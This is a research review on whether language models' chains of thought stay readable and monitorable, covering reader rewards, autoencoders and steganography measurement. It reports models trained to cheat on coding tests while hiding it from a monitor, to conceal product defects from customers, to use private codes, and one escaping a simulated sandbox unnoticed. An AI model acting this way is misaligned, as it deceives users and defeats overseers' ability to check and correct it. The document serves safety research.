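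The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for the contractors to spot, which suggests that what fools a small model also tends to fool a hurried person. When the game had no sneaky role, the contractors got no better at judging solutions from one round to the next, which suggests that the role is necessary to the method. But both results come from a pilot study with design flaws.

The verifier's size also mattered. When it was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, which would be a reason to prefer an outside reader. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable. However, badly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

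The verifier learns from solutions that the researchers have marked against known answers, so training doesn't push it to adopt the prover's habits unless they are associated with correct solutions. This marking also limits the method to problems with known answers.

### Answering from the reasoning alone

A model can learn to read its own text without any verifier. In Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, a Llama model with 8 billion weights reads a question and writes 50 to 150 tokens of reasoning. A program then deletes the question, and the same model has to answer from the reasoning alone. (In mathematics, a process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its current state.)

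The reward is the difference between two log-probabilities:

reward = log-probability of the right answer from the new reasoning − log-probability of the right answer from the original model's reasoning

A frozen copy of the original model computes the second term, which mainly corrects for how easy the question is. The writer itself answers from the new reasoning, so the model in that role isn't frozen.

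The table shows the percent accuracy of this method and of a version in which the question stays visible. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school maths problems, ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and MMLU covers many academic subjects. Each addition problem has fifteen numbers.

| Test | Before training | Question deleted | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
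| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| Addition | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

Deleting the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of drops on MMLU and GSM8K. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing among four options, so a good deal of the large gains over it probably came just from learning to answer in the expected form.

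Before training, the model answered the addition problems by listing all the numbers and then stating a wrong total. Afterwards it added the numbers one at a time, in steps anyone can check, such as "calculate 6 + 89 = 95".

Viteri and colleagues also tested training without part of the reader's learning. Reinforcement learning usually treats the reward as a fixed number, but here the reward depends on the weights being trained, so each update can also directly teach the model to get the right answer from its text. Removing this part of the update lowered average accuracy from 66.6% to 62.0%, mostly because of addition and MMLU, but raised accuracy on GSM8K from 57.1% to 62.2%. The reader still changed along with the writer, but teaching it directly isn't essential on every task.

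Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's reasoning on GSM8K problems, taken from different points in its training, to three outside readers: Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. On average over three runs, these models gave the right answer a higher probability as Llama's own reward rose. Viteri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is in natural language, because GPT-2 is probably too weak to decode a sophisticated hidden message.

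This is good evidence that the answer wasn't in a code that only Llama could read, but weaker evidence that the reasoning steps were readable. If the reasoning ends with the answer, GPT-2 can simply copy it, however strange the rest of the text is. Hiding the end of the reasoning from the other models, as RLTR does, would have been a stricter test. Viteri and colleagues didn't test the reasoning on human readers either.

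They attribute the text staying in English to a KL penalty and to gradient descent, which seems to find ordinary reasoning more easily than a code. They acknowledge that the model could still work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning to match. Deleting the question ensures that the text is sufficient to reach the answer, but doesn't ensure that it describes how the model did so.

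### Rewarding text that predicts the output

Another approach uses no outside reader and no right answers. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. For each prompt, the model writes several chains, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain is

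log (probability of its output after this chain ÷ average probability of that output after all the chains) ÷ length of the output

Suppose the model writes four chains, and one output has a probability of 80% after its own chain but 20%, 10% and 10% after the others. The average of the four is 30%, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero. On average, the reward before dividing by length estimates the mutual information between chain and output, which is how much the chain reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt does. The most informative quarter of the chains all get the same reward, so that training concentrates on the others.

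A private code could satisfy this reward perfectly. The warehouse inspector could begin its reasoning with "Tuesday" whenever it was about to have a pallet moved and "Thursday" otherwise. The inspector could then predict the action from its reasoning, but no one else could.

Anwar and colleagues therefore constrain how the model responds to a chain. Given the same prompt and chain, its output probabilities must stay close to those of the model before this training. They measure closeness with the χ² divergence, which is similar to KL divergence but penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The original inspector didn't respond to "Tuesday" by moving pallets, so giving the word that meaning now carries a penalty.

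The constraint in effect partly freezes the reader. This reader is the original model, which is a copy of the writer rather than an outsider. The constraint doesn't limit which chains the writer produces, so the writer can still exploit the original model's existing quirks.

### Three degraded models

Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose chains of thought had become less useful to a monitor. They made one of these models by training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to shorten its reasoning. Another OpenAI model rated each chain on how easy it was to follow and whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer. On a set of hard science questions, the combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the new reward recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

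On two other sets of questions, the method recovered 42% and 24% of the lost monitorability, so the abstract's claim that it recovers "most or all" overstates the result for this model.

The second model, from the Qwen family, had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. It had also learned to keep the cheating out of its chain, because its earlier training had rewarded it for evading a monitor. The table shows what happened with and without the constraint, in percent:

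| Model | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating caught by monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| New reward only | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| New reward and constraint | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

Without the constraint, the model rarely cheated or solved the problem, and about two-thirds of its programs presumably failed even the visible tests. With the constraint, it solved far more problems and the monitor raised few false alarms, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

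Anwar and colleagues trained the third model, gpt-oss-120b, to deceive customers, using invented company documents that told it to conceal product defects and warned that a monitor would read its reasoning. Before training with the new reward, the model denied defects 55.6% of the time, and a monitor recognised 39.5% of those denials as deceptive. After training with the reward and the constraint, it denied defects 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Without the constraint, it never denied a defect. The constraint seems to have preserved some of the deception by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.

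The training changed what the programming and customer-service models did as well as how clearly they reasoned. Most of the increase in correct programs came from chains of reasoning after which the cheating model would already have written correct code. The change in behaviour is welcome, but it makes it harder to tell how much more informative the reasoning became for a given behaviour.

### Can outsiders use the more informative chains?

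Anwar and colleagues also trained a Qwen-based model whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. Two monitors read a harmful or borderline request and part of the model's chain, then predicted whether the response would be unsafe. The table shows their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Set of requests | GPT-4.1-nano before | GPT-4.1-nano after | Qwen3.5 before | Qwen3.5 after |
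|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5 | 70.2 | 63.8 | 74.6 |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 73.4 |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3 | 66.1 | 64.5 | 69.8 |

GPT-4.1-nano comes from a different family and had no part in the training, so its improvement shows that the chains became more informative to an outsider as well as to the writer. The Qwen monitor improved more on all three sets, though neither monitor became reliable. Qwen's larger improvement might be because it is related to the writer or because it is a better reader.

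The chains also tended to get longer, roughly doubling in length on a set of ethical questions. Developers who pay for every token may decide that the improvement isn't worth the extra cost.

In an earlier information-theoretic study, Anwar and colleagues compared this reward with one from a fixed reader. They rewarded the writer for passing tests and for looking honest to a frozen monitor, then added one of two rewards. The first was for chains that were informative about the output. The second was 1 if the monitor correctly judged from the chain whether the writer was cheating, and −1 if it didn't. On programming and maths, the monitor ended up about equally accurate with either reward, although only the second required the researchers to know which outputs were cheating. The informative-chain reward had less clear-cut results on a third task, translating theorems into a formal language.

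For programming and maths, the writer and the frozen monitor started as the same Qwen model. The comparison therefore suggests that a fixed reader may add little if it is a copy of the writer, but it doesn't show what a reader from another model family would add.

### Natural language autoencoders

While a language model processes text, it represents its internal state as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026 to describe these activations in words. An autoencoder turns its input into a compact code, in this case a short piece of English, and then rebuilds the input from the code.

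Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the two parts of a natural language autoencoder, which both begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, or writer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description. The reconstructor, or reader, receives only the description and uses it to estimate the original activation. The closer the estimate, the more reward the verbalizer receives. The reconstructor is trained at the same time to rebuild activations from the verbalizer's descriptions. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

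Of the designs in which the reader learns, this one seems the most exposed to private codes. The reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's own text, and training includes no known answers or sneaky opponent to hinder such a code. The pair could succeed with any set of strings that distinguished the activations.

Two things keep the descriptions close to English. Before joint training, both networks learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. During joint training, a KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving away from the style it learned from those summaries. According to Šekrst and Geld, the inventors accept that the reconstruction reward alone does not require the text to be readable or its meaning to be connected to the activation. As usual, the KL penalty does not rule out ordinary phrases with private meanings.

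One of the inventors' experiments suggests that the words keep at least some of their usual meaning. Before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation indicated that the line would end with "rabbit". The inventors changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and used the difference to alter Claude's internal state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. If "rabbit" had been a private code for something unrelated, replacing it with "mouse" would probably not have had this effect.

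### What other readers learn from the descriptions

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal things that a model picks up but doesn't report. They had Qwen3-8B read blog posts, extracts from old books and English essays by people with different first languages. They asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's historical period or the essayist's native language, using 32 wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the source text.

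Qwen3-8B is a fixed reader in this test, because it didn't train with the verbalizer and the reconstructor. It isn't an outside reader, though, because both of them started as copies of it. So the result shows that the pair's language stayed readable to the original model, but not whether a different kind of reader could understand it.

Claude Opus 4.8 was such a reader in most of the other tests. It used the descriptions to judge, for example, which word a Qwen model had been trained to keep secret, or whether the model had invented a record it was supposed to look up. Scores on all the tracked tests rose sharply during the first 100 steps of joint training, so the descriptions became more useful to a model from another company. Opus was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both read the source texts, so a strong reader has less to learn from a weak model's activations.

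After those 100 steps, the reconstructions kept improving until training ended at step 500, but the descriptions became less useful to Opus for identifying a book's period or the method behind a maths answer.

Bazzani and Mossing think this could happen without a private code. The verbalizer may drop details that help an auditor in favour of details that help rebuild the activation, and it could do well by repeating the source text. One version of the verbalizer, which received twelve neighbouring activations instead of one, quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the source, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. An outsider can read such a quotation but learns little from it about the model's state.

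Adding an outside reader to the reward also helped with another problem, the many false claims in the descriptions. For the last 50 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 reward claims it could confirm from the text and penalise claims it could show were false. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. But when they penalised false claims throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid the frozen judge's penalties by being vague. It described one passage as an "academic event or presentation announcement", which was less likely to be penalised than naming the university but also less useful.

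### Identifying a state without explaining it

The passage about the academic event also shows how a false description can help the reconstructor. The source text announces a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard verbalizer's description was about promoting Korean language and culture at American universities, but named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. Much of this is wrong, but "Korean language event at an American university" still narrows down the activation a great deal.

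Šekrst and Geld base their main objection on this gap. If the reconstructor succeeds, the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but it may still be wrong about what the activation does. A reader can check the name of a university against the source text, but has no such text for checking a claim that the model has a particular belief or plan.

Experiments on the activation can help, but Šekrst and Geld think they often support less than people take from them. For example, the descriptions sometimes indicate that a model believes it is being tested. When the inventors made prompts more realistic or altered the model's state directly, the descriptions changed as expected. But a state that only registered how artificial the prompt looked would have responded in the same way. The experiments show that the model represents something that differs between tests and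 real use, but they don't establish that this is a belief.

The rabbit experiment is harder to dismiss because the edit changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that such interventions are the better standard, and their objection applies mainly to descriptions that nobody has tested this way. Anthropic already uses these tools to audit models before release, but it too looks for independent evidence before fully trusting a finding.

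Bazzani and Mossing's results give the objection some support. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading hint, and Opus judged from the description whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor an improved verbalizer raised the score much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which such descriptions were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They suggest that the activations may contain little information of this kind. If so, no reader reward could get it into the descriptions. If the information is there, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that help rebuild the activation may still do little to make it include that information, whereas Hase and Potts's reward depends on predicting the effects of prompt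 changes.

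## How readable existing models' text is to other models

Developers usually train reasoning models without rewarding them for how useful their text is to a reader. Other models can often follow the text anyway, so a reader reward is worth adding only if it improves on that starting point.

### Finishing a stronger model's reasoning

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models working on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law-school entrance exams. They gave increasingly long portions of each chain to two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which had to continue the reasoning to an answer. RLTR's reader does the same task, but nobody had trained the 12 models in this study to make that task easier.

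Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all the portions, from the first 2% of a chain to the whole chain. For example, if a reader is right 20%, 40%, 60% and 100% of the time after each successive quarter of the chain, the average is 55%. If the chain doesn't help until its last quarter, the accuracies might be 20%, 20%, 20% and 100%, which average 40%.

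A writer could score well on this measure by stating the answer in its first sentence. Second-order transfer utility is supposed to catch that. For each chain, Roytburg and colleagues find the point at which the reader first answers correctly. The writer's score is then

second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) ÷ log 50

where h(x) is the share of chains in which the first success comes at point x, and there are 50 possible points, one for every 2% of the chain. If the first success always comes at the same point, the score is 0. If the successes are spread evenly over five points, it is log 5 ÷ log 50 ≈ 0.41, and if they are spread evenly over all 50, it is 1.

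This doesn't quite measure how gradually a chain reveals its solution, because each chain contributes only one point. A writer that revealed the whole answer at once, at a random place in every chain, would score 1.

The table shows six of the 12 writers. Accuracy is in percent. The other columns are ranks, where 1 means the shortest chains or the highest transfer utility.

| Writer | Accuracy | Shortness | First-order | Second-order |
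|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral Small | 62 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate and most concise models write the least useful chains. That fits gpt-oss-120b, but Kimi ranked first on transfer utility with one of the highest accuracies, and the most concise model ranked seventh. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer utility, but ranking the 12 models by overall accuracy gives a correlation of only about −0.17. Length is a better predictor (+0.68), presumably because longer chains spell out more steps. The test also used only problems that all the large models had solved, so it provides little evidence about the hard problems on which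 Sullivan and Koller expect drift.

Transfer utility sometimes predicts whether a small model can spot mistakes, which is the more useful result for monitoring. In maths, it correlated at about 0.9 with the monitor's precision, the share of flagged chains that were wrong. In the logic puzzles, where the researchers had planted errors, precision also rose with transfer utility, but the monitor didn't catch a larger share of the wrong chains. In science, the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that a small model can recheck a sum but can't recheck a chemistry fact it never learned, and a clear chain doesn't help much with that.

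### Chains that contain the answer

All such tests have the problem that the reader may simply copy the answer from the text. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, show how much this matters. They cut each chain into ten parts and gave four weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on. The reader either had to answer at once ("force-answer" mode) or could continue reasoning first ("free-generation" mode).

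With the complete chain, the readers came within half a percentage point of the writer's accuracy on AIME maths problems, although the weakest reader solved only 16% of the problems by itself. But when the readers had to answer immediately, they were mostly copying the answer from the chain, since 94.5% of their first correct answers came when the chain already contained the right number.

When the readers could continue reasoning, 88% of their first successes on AIME came before the answer appeared. This is better evidence that the unfinished reasoning helped, but some of these successes come from the reader's own ability, as can also happen with RLTR's reader. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on knowledge, readers often did well before seeing any of the chain.

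A model's text can also reveal an answer piece by piece. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the answer is a grid that the solver fills in from clues. Readers that had to answer immediately had typically seen 83% of the correct entries by the time they first succeeded, compared with 38% for readers that could continue.

Roytburg and colleagues checked for copying by scoring only the portions before the correct answer first appeared. The ranking of writers stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. But a chain can make the answer obvious without stating it. If a chain stops at "so the total is 36 + 18 =", the reader can answer from that line alone, even if everything before it is gibberish.

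### Readers that agree with each other

Another approach is to measure how often two models given the same chain reach the same answer, right or wrong. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) measured this across five models and called it consistency. To limit copying, they first had another model delete any explicit statement of the answer from the chain.

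On MedCalc-Bench, where models calculate clinical values from patient notes, sharing a chain raised consistency from 25% to as much as 66%. On a task where models had to work out an instruction from examples, consistency rose from 54% to 62%.

Readers followed bad reasoning as well as good. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b on the medical questions fell from 45% with no chain to 24% with chains from a much weaker model, while chains from the stronger model QwQ raised the weak model's accuracy from 10% to 34%. Consistency is therefore a better measure of legibility than accuracy, because a reader can understand an argument perfectly and still be wrong to believe it, though text that is merely decisive also scores well on consistency.

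Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate reasoning chains from four sources. The more consistent sources got better ratings. Chains from gpt-oss-20b scored significantly lower for clarity than those from another model, DAPO, which fits with the low transfer utility of the gpt-oss models. But four sources are very few, and the participants rated the reasoning without having to use it.

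In one of the best-rated sources, two models proposed each next sentence and a third chose the candidate it scored as least surprising. Like Lazaridou and colleagues' rerankers, this method changes no weights, and an outside model influences the wording throughout.

### Does outcome-only training make text harder to read?

Sullivan and Koller tested this directly in the experiments that accompany their theorems. They trained each of three small base models (models trained only to predict text) on school maths problems with two methods, outcome-only training and supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

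Three other small models then read the chains, cut off at ten points from 0% to 90% of the way through, and guessed which answer the writer would give. The readers never saw the question, so they had to rely on the chain. A guess counted as correct if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong. This test is stricter than the ones above, and it separates a reader's ability to follow the writer from its ability at maths.

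For each cut, Sullivan and Koller subtracted the readers' success on the supervised model's chains from their success on the outcome-only model's chains. The area under the curve of these differences summarizes them across cuts, and a negative area means the outcome-only text was harder to follow. They also compared checkpoints with matched accuracy and had models from runs with other seeds read each other's chains.

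| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training (%) | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Accuracy, outcome-only (%) | 23 | 12 | 79 |
| Accuracy, supervised (%) | 32 | 24 | 63 |
| Outside readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Outside readers, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Other seeds as readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Other seeds as readers, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

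Outcome-only training made text less readable than supervised training did for Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen had little to learn. Before training, its first answer was already right 41% of the time, but it kept inventing and answering more questions, and only its last answer counted. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and their language changed as they did.

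The effect may be smaller than it looks from the numbers. The areas probably count each tenth of the chain as one unit, in which case Llama's −0.24 is an average difference of less than three percentage points per cut, with most of it presumably in the later cuts. If the whole chain counted as one unit, Qwen's 0.56 would require an average difference of over 60 percentage points per cut, even though nobody can guess the answer at the early cuts.

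Sullivan and Koller infer from the last two rows that each outcome-only run drifts in its own direction, so even a model with the same starting point and training problems may be a poor monitor. Differences in the readers' skill complicate this inference. The outcome-only Llama and Gemma runs were worse at maths than the supervised ones, which could make them worse readers, while the outcome-only Qwen runs were better. Matching accuracy removes much of this problem, and a gap remains for all three models. For Llama and Gemma, the other seeds also lost less than the outside readers did. That would be surprising if each run had drifted entirely independently, so some of the drift may be shared.

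The sample chains are mostly plain English with mistakes in it. One Llama chain contains "2 - 25 = 23" where it should subtract 2 from 25. In a Gemma chain, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more, but the chain gives Lily "50 + 50 = 100 friends" and then adds Amy's extra 20 to reach the correct total of 120. Either chain would be good enough for a reader that only had to predict the answer, but not for a person checking the steps.

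Pal and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result when they gave two small models outcome-only training on the medical questions and passed the models' chains to the same five readers. The readers agreed more often after training, with consistency rising from 11% to 39% for one writer and from 25% to 46% for the other. With the first writer, however, the readers' accuracy did not improve (30% before training and 29% after).

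Pal and colleagues compare a model with an earlier version of itself, whereas Sullivan and Koller compare it with a copy trained to imitate worked solutions. Their results can both hold if outcome-only training makes a weak model's rambling more focused but leaves it less clear than training on good examples would have. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that whether training makes text more or less readable depends on the task. None of this shows what happens over the much longer training runs used for commercial models.

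### Strange text in deployed models

People who use AI agents for programming already complain about the agents' prose. Sullivan and Koller give an example of "Claudish", the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. Users have built translators for this style, and some instruct their agents to write in a simplified English designed for technical manuals.

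That is annoying, but a patient reader can still work out the meaning. Some hidden reasoning is much harder to understand. When the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it found passages with lines such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by the ordinary "Now final code steps".

Jose's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 reasoning models and found that illegible reasoning is fairly common. Most of the models, with Claude as the exception, wrote nonsensical passages in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning and then gave a readable final answer. Their reasoning also became less legible on harder questions.

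Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported more reassuring results in the same year. They had an AI judge score chains of thought for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the chain contained everything a person would need to reach the same output. The leading models they tested did well on both.

The two findings are compatible, since a model's text can be readable on average and still include some nonsense. But a strong judge may also overrate readability. Roytburg and colleagues prefer weak readers because a chain can read smoothly while skipping a step that only a strong model can fill in.

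Outsiders can't easily check whether the newest commercial models' reasoning is readable, because the companies usually provide only summaries of it. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini for this reason. A summary would probably look readable even if the original reasoning did not. Sullivan and Koller report that Panfilov and colleagues extracted hidden reasoning from commercial services in 2026, and that it too contained text people can't read.

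### Do the strange passages do any work?

Sullivan and Koller think a model can read the apparent nonsense in its own chain of thought, because the nonsense is useful to it. They cite an experiment by Jose in which accuracy fell by 53% when a model could use only the legible parts of its chain. If they are right, the nonsense is a code private to that model.

But Jose also found that when a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more or less likely to be correct than the others. The strange passages could therefore be habits that training reinforced only because they happened to appear in correct chains of thought.

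Neither result is conclusive. A model that reasons equally well in English and in its own shorthand would also show no link between legibility and accuracy. Deleting passages from a reasoning chain leaves the model with text unlike anything it normally writes, which might lower its accuracy even if the passages meant nothing.

A passage can also be useful without meaning anything. Every token a model writes gives it another round of computation, whatever the token is. Pal and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained models to use dummy tokens in this way, and other work in which models reasoned successfully with invalid intermediate steps. So "useful to the model" doesn't imply "legible to the model", as Sullivan and Koller suppose.

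They did check their own small models for this by replacing each chain with one of similar length that the model had written for a different question. The probability of the original answer fell in every case, so the words in the chain mattered. But a chain about a different question points to a different answer, and these chains were mostly ordinary English. It would be more informative to take a chain from a large model and replace only the strange passage with other gibberish of the same length. The passage would be at most filler if accuracy held up, but if accuracy fell, the particular words would matter and an overseer who skipped them would miss part of the reasoning.

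How a reader reward would affect accuracy depends on what the unreadable passages are. If they are leftovers, the model can drop them without losing accuracy. If they are filler, it can replace them with readable text of the same length. If they are a code for something the model can't easily put into English, making them readable may reduce accuracy.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A chain of thought can also be easy to read but leave out most of the reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

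The November study tracks two abilities that make monitoring harder. One is how much a model can work out without writing anything down, which improves as the base model's perplexity falls and with some changes to the architecture. The other is controllability, or how well the model can control what its chain of thought contains, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase. OpenAI calls both of these imperfect proxies. A model may still write out reasoning it could have done silently, or include information it could have left out.

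The link with perplexity is awkward for developers because the first stage of training aims to lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. The post also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before it writes the next token. When OpenAI released Astra in September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model was better at avoiding monitoring.

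The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, similarly reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing any working, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested had reached problems of about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the jump is large. A 40-minute problem can have many steps that an overseer would want to see, and it leaves much more room for a complicated plan than a six-minute problem does.

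A reader reward might lead a model that can work silently to write its steps down, because a weaker reader would need them, but it wouldn't make the model depend on those steps. On many tasks, Yu and colleagues saw reasoning that had no effect on the answer, and this should become more common as models get better at working silently.

The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though doing so over tens of thousands of words was still difficult. The test doesn't show how often models would do this without being told to.

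If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on what the models do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to cover actions as well as text, but actions are also getting harder to monitor. In one AISI test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in another 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

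## Hidden messages in readable text: measurement and defence

Text that other models can follow may still carry a hidden message, as the warehouse report with its ten free choices of wording showed. Research on steganography supports using a fixed outside reader to measure hidden messages, but gives less support to using a reader reward to prevent them.

### Usable information

The classical way to look for a hidden message is to search for statistical differences between the text and other text known to contain none. Anwar and colleagues argue in their decision-theoretic account of February 2026 that this can't work for chains of thought. Nobody has a reliable collection of chains without hidden messages, and normal chains vary a great deal between models. A good enough hiding method also leaves no statistical difference to find.

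They look instead at what a text enables its readers to do. A model usually hides information so that somebody can act on it, so the information should affect the actions of a reader who can decode it. For a given reader and a given question, they define

usable information = best score with the text − best score without the text

The score can be accuracy or anything else the auditor cares about. "Best" means the best that this kind of reader can do. Usable information is never negative, because a reader can always ignore the text. Unlike Shannon's classical measure of information, it depends on the reader. A reader who knows no French gets no usable information from a French text, however much information the text contains.

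### The steganographic gap

The measure of hiding compares two readers of the same text:

steganographic gap = usable information for the intended reader − usable information for the outside reader

Anwar and colleagues call the intended reader the Receiver and the outside reader the Sentinel. The outside reader should be about as capable as the intended one but shouldn't know the code.

Suppose an auditor suspects that the warehouse inspector's reports secretly tell the forklift driver whether a supervisor is on the floor. The auditor gives the reports to the driver and to an outside model, and asks both whether a supervisor was there. The invented results, in percent correct, are:

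| | Without the report | With the report | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift driver | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Outside reader | 50 | 55 | 5 |

The gap is 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points. Dividing by the driver's 40 gives a normalised gap of 0.875, so the outside reader misses seven-eighths of what the driver can use. If the auditor had asked only about leaking pallets, the same reports could have shown no gap.

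The scores without the report matter too, because a driver who could see the whole floor might score 90% without reading anything. A score of 90% with the report would then be no reason for suspicion, since the report would have added nothing.

A model writes its chain of thought for itself to read. The auditor has the model answer immediately, once with the chain and once without it, and then does the same with another model.

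### Giving the second role to a fixed reader

The outside reader doesn't have to learn anything during this test, so the auditor can use the same frozen model as the reader throughout the writer's training. Anwar and colleagues suggest using people, or models with roughly human comprehension, as outside readers if the aim is to keep reasoning understandable to human overseers.

A frozen reader's score without the text doesn't depend on what the writer writes. Under this definition, rewarding the writer for the score the reader gets with the text is therefore the same as rewarding the text's usable information.

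A developer could penalise the gap instead, with some weight μ below 1. Suppose the auditor's question is the writer's own task, and the scores without the text stay constant. Then

task score − μ × gap = (1 − μ) × task score + μ × outside reader's score + constant

Dividing by 1 − μ gives the task reward plus a reader reward with λ = μ ÷ (1 − μ). So on the writer's own task, penalising the gap is equivalent to adding a reader reward. The two differ when the auditor asks about something else. A reader reward for the supervisor question would encourage the inspector to mention supervisors openly, but the inspector could avoid the gap penalty either by doing that or by revealing nothing about supervisors to anyone.

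The choice of reader matters in both cases. The table could look the same if the reports were plain but the outside reader was too weak to follow them. Anwar and colleagues prove that such false alarms can occur, and recommend comparing several outside readers. A gap that persists with very capable readers is better evidence of hiding.

### What the measure caught

Current models are not good at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on text they had made opaque themselves. In the first experiment, a Qwen model wrote out its reasoning on maths and other problems, and the researchers enciphered a growing share of the words in the outside reader's copy. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. With a smaller outside reader and little enciphering, the gap was negative because the smaller model gained more from the reasoning.

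They then trained models to use private vocabularies. The gap reached 0.92 when the outside reader had learned the same task without the vocabulary, but was about zero when one model filled both roles.

A third experiment is relevant to whether the reader should be built differently from the writer. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher, and the gap grew with more training. The gap was smaller when the outside reader was also a GPT-4.1 model than when it was a GPT-5 model. This may be because related models share tendencies that help them decode each other's text. If so, a related reader would underestimate how much the writer's text hides. But GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference.

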